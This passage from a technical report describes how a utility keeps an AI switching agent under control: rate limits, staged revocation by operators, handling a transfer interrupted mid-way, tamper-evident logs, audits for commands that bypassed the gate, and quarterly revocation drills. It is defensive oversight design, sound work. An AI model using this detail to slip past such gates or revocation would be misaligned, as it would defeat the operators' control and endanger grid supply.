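|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 300 | At most 1 | 67% |
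| 1 minute | 30 | At most 1 | 7% |
| 10 seconds | 5 | At most 1 | 1% |

Fast revocation is still worthwhile with the rate limit, because it makes even that one transfer unlikely. The utility needs both, since a fault in the gate could remove the rate limit.

The gate has to measure the time since the last transfer, because a counter that resets each clock hour could let the agent make four transfers just before 18:00 and four just after. The gate must also store the time of the last transfer where a restart cannot erase it. CISA suggests watching for systems that send messages too frequently. If the agent sends requests every few seconds, the utility should investigate even though the gate blocks them.

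### The order in which staff withdraw access

CISA advises companies to define in advance when to disconnect systems and which staff may do it. In the example, any system operator may withdraw the agent's access without asking a manager or knowing the cause. The operator works through these steps until the danger has passed:

1. End the agent's session and refuse it new credentials. One button on the operator's screen does both within five seconds.
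2. Turn the key switch that cuts the link between the gate and the control system. This takes another five seconds.
3. Finish or reverse any transfer in progress, which takes up to a minute.
4. Block the sequencer's account at the gateway that relays commands to the switches. The operators' own accounts continue to work.
5. Tag the 12 switches in the control system, which takes about three minutes.
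6. Send crews to set the switches to local control.

The operator has to deal with the unfinished transfer before blocking the sequencer or tagging the switches, because either step would also block the command that separates the feeders.

Local control is the slowest step but the hardest to bypass. Snohomish County PUD's *Transmission Switching Procedures (115kV)* describe an even stronger block for some high-voltage switches before work on a line. An employee checks that the switch is open, disconnects its motor from the mechanism, locks it and attaches a tag, so no software command can close the switch. The employee may also cut the motor's power supply. For one type of substation switch, the utility's *Substation Switching Procedures* require a worker to reconnect the mechanism on site before the system operator can close the switch remotely.

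Two crews that need 25 minutes per switch can set the agent's 12 switches to local in two and a half hours. If the agent had access to all 400 switches, the same crews would need 83 hours. Limiting the agent to a few switches therefore makes its access easier to withdraw as well as less dangerous. This advantage disappears if an intruder takes over the whole control system.

### Revocation halfway through a transfer

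At 17:42, Feeder 14 carries 7.4 MW and Feeder 22 carries 4.1 MW. Each is rated at 8 MW. The load on Feeder 14 is rising, so the agent asks to transfer a section that draws 2.2 MW to Feeder 22. Feeder 14 would then carry 5.2 MW and Feeder 22 would carry 6.3 MW.

The tie switch T3 closes at 17:42:10, and the section switch S3 is due to open 15 seconds later. At 17:42:15, the operator sees the load on Feeder 22 jump and withdraws the agent's access. The agent can no longer send commands, but the two feeders are still tied together.

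Utilities routinely tie feeders together for short periods. The *Distribution Network Operation Manual* from TasNetworks, the grid company in Tasmania, includes a procedure for it. While the feeders are tied, a fault on the section draws 3,500 amperes from each, 7,000 in total, but a recloser on the section can interrupt only 6,000. The utility accepts this risk for the 15 seconds of a normal transfer, but leaving the feeders tied for ten minutes would expose the network for 40 times as long.

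Opening a feeder's breaker at the substation would make things worse. If the operator opened the one on Feeder 14, Feeder 22 would supply all 11.5 MW through the tie, 44% above its rating. The same would happen to Feeder 14 if the operator opened the breaker on Feeder 22. The utility therefore prepares three ways to end the transfer:

| Ending | Switches to open | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | T3 | Normally |
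| Finish | S3 | T3 does not open, or the usual feeder could not carry the section |
| De-energise | T3 and S3 | Someone may be touching the line |

If the operator doesn't choose within ten seconds, the sequencer reverses the transfer, which here returns Feeder 14 to 7.4 MW, still below its rating. If neither switch opens, a crew has to separate the feeders by hand.

During a transfer, a gate that fails closed could block the command that separates the feeders. The gate therefore has to check all three ways the transfer can end before it releases the first switch command, and the sequencer must be able to carry out any of them without another check. The sequencer has to be on the control system's side of the key switch and use its own account. Otherwise, turning the key or letting the agent's credential expire could leave the feeders tied.

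Control-room software can prepare some of these steps. Oracle's *Example Return to Nominal Scenarios*, documentation for a utility's switching software, describes how the software adds steps for returning the network to normal, including closing one device to tie two circuits and then opening another to separate them. Staff can run through a switching plan in a study mode before operating real equipment.

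Engineers also have to confirm that each switch can break a tie between feeders. Snohomish County PUD's *Distribution Switching Devices and Equipment* prohibits using load-break elbows, a type of plug-in connector on underground cables, to make or separate ties between two substations. If T3 could close onto a second source but not safely interrupt the current between the feeders, the transfer could not be reversed at T3, so T3 should not be on the agent's list.

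### Reconstructing the transfer from its log record

The gate and the control system write one record for each request. The record for the interrupted transfer contains these fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Number 1,204, with the hash of record 1,203 |
| Authority | Numbers of the shift permit and the credential; name of the operator on duty |
| Agent | Account, server and checksums of the weights, instructions and tools |
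| Request | Move section 3 to Feeder 22, received at 17:42:06 |
| Measurements | Feeder 14: 7.4 MW; Feeder 22: 4.1 MW; section 3: 2.2 MW; all taken at 17:41:58 |
| Prediction while tied | Feeder 14: 6.0 MW; Feeder 22: 5.5 MW |
| Prediction afterwards | Feeder 14: 5.2 MW; Feeder 22: 6.3 MW |
| Gate's decision | Released at 17:42:07, with the result of each check |
| Switch confirmations | T3 closed at 17:42:10 and opened at 17:42:27 |
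| Measurement while tied | Feeder 14: 5.9 MW; Feeder 22: 5.6 MW |
| Revocation | By the operator at 17:42:15; reason in telephone or radio recording, if any |
| Final state | Section 3 on Feeder 14, confirmed by switch position and load |

An investigator can use this record to check whether the agent had permission. The permit and credential were valid, the model was the approved version, and section 3 drew less than 3 MW. The measurements were eight seconds old when the request arrived. The transfer would have left Feeder 22 at 79% of its rating, within the 85% limit.

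The record also shows why the load jumped and alarmed the operator. When T3 closed, Feeder 22 took over part of Feeder 14's load, and its own load rose from 4.1 to 5.6 MW. The gate had predicted 5.5 MW, so the jump was normal and the revocation was unnecessary. The recorded times show that the feeders were tied for 17 seconds. The utility can restore the agent's access on the next shift and show operators the predicted load so that they recognise such a jump.

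The record is less informative about why the agent chose section 3 over another. Rerunning the same model version on the stored measurements is a better guide to this than the agent's own explanation, but it is not conclusive.

The final state includes the load because a switch may report the wrong position. Snohomish's operators similarly confirm that each breaker indicates closed and shows load when they restore a substation. Snohomish also records the radio and telephone calls used for switching. Such recordings are useful when an operator withdraws an agent's access after a call from a crew.

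Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof but don't yet have an answer. CISA recommends sending records of privileged sessions out of the control network over a path that nobody can use to get back in. The utility does this with each record and keeps it on a separate server for three years. Each month, an auditor compares a sample of these records with the switches' own event logs to look for commands that bypassed the gate.

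### A timed revocation drill

A procedure that works on paper may fail on a night shift when nobody can find the key. CISA advises companies to review their incident plans at least every quarter and test them at least once a year. The utility in the example holds a drill every quarter for each of its five shift teams:

1. Engineers connect a copy of the agent's server to a spare switch controller on a test bench. A test program sends harmless commands to it every two seconds, with the gate's rate limit turned off.
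2. At a time the team does not know in advance, the supervisor tells the operator to withdraw access and starts the clock.
3. The operator ends the session and turns the key switch. In one drill a year, the operator's login does not work, as happened in Ukraine, and the operator has only the key.
4. Engineers read the time of the last command from the spare controller, not from the agent's log.
5. The team then resolves a simulated transfer that has stopped halfway, and a crew sets one real switch to local control.

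The team passes if the spare controller accepts no command more than 30 seconds after the supervisor's order, the simulated feeders separate within 60 seconds, and the crew sets the switch to local within 45 minutes. The 30-second limit is longer than the procedure should take, to allow for an operator who is on the telephone. At most 15 commands from the test program could get through in that time. The engineers must synchronise the clocks beforehand, because an error of ten seconds could turn a failure into a pass.

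If a team misses any of the limits, its operators cannot issue a permit until they repeat the drill successfully. The five teams complete a total of 20 drills a year. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The rate limit and the short-lived credentials therefore have to keep the damage small when revocation is slow.

The drill should use the live command path only after careful preparation, because a mistake could interrupt supply. But a test bench may not reveal a wiring error in the control room, so once a year the utility also turns the real key switch while the agent is idle and confirms that a harmless test request cannot reach the sequencer.

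### False alarms, lost availability and practice

Frequent checks sometimes stop an agent that is working correctly. Suppose one in 200 credential checks fails by mistake. If the agent renewed its credential 72 times in a shift, about 30% of shifts would include at least one false stop. With just-in-time access, it would need only five credentials, and 2.5% of shifts would include one. Just-in-time access is therefore more reliable as well as safer in this example. The utility can allow a retry after a missing measurement, but a wrong checksum should end the permit.

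Operators also withdraw access by mistake, as in the transfer at 17:42, and the utility should not penalise them for it. If operators have to write a long report after every false alarm, they may wait for more evidence before turning the key. Stopping the agent usually does little harm because the operator can make the transfer by hand. In the example, the operator has to do so before the load on Feeder 14 reaches 8 MW, which is expected at 18:30.

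To keep operators in practice, the utility turns the agent off one day a week. At five transfers a day, each of its ten operators makes about two manual transfers a month. The days off also reveal any new dependence on the agent, such as a feeder that would regularly exceed its rating on those days.

Operators may also approve frequent requests out of habit. One remedy under development, according to NIST, is for a person to approve a plan in advance instead of each action. The shift permit works similarly. However, an operator needs only about ten minutes a day to approve five transfers, and five requests are too few to cause much fatigue. Letting this agent act alone would save those ten minutes, but the utility would have to pay for longer studies, stricter limits and 20 drills a year. The utility would do better to keep operator approval until the agent makes many more transfers or has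 to make them faster than an operator can respond.
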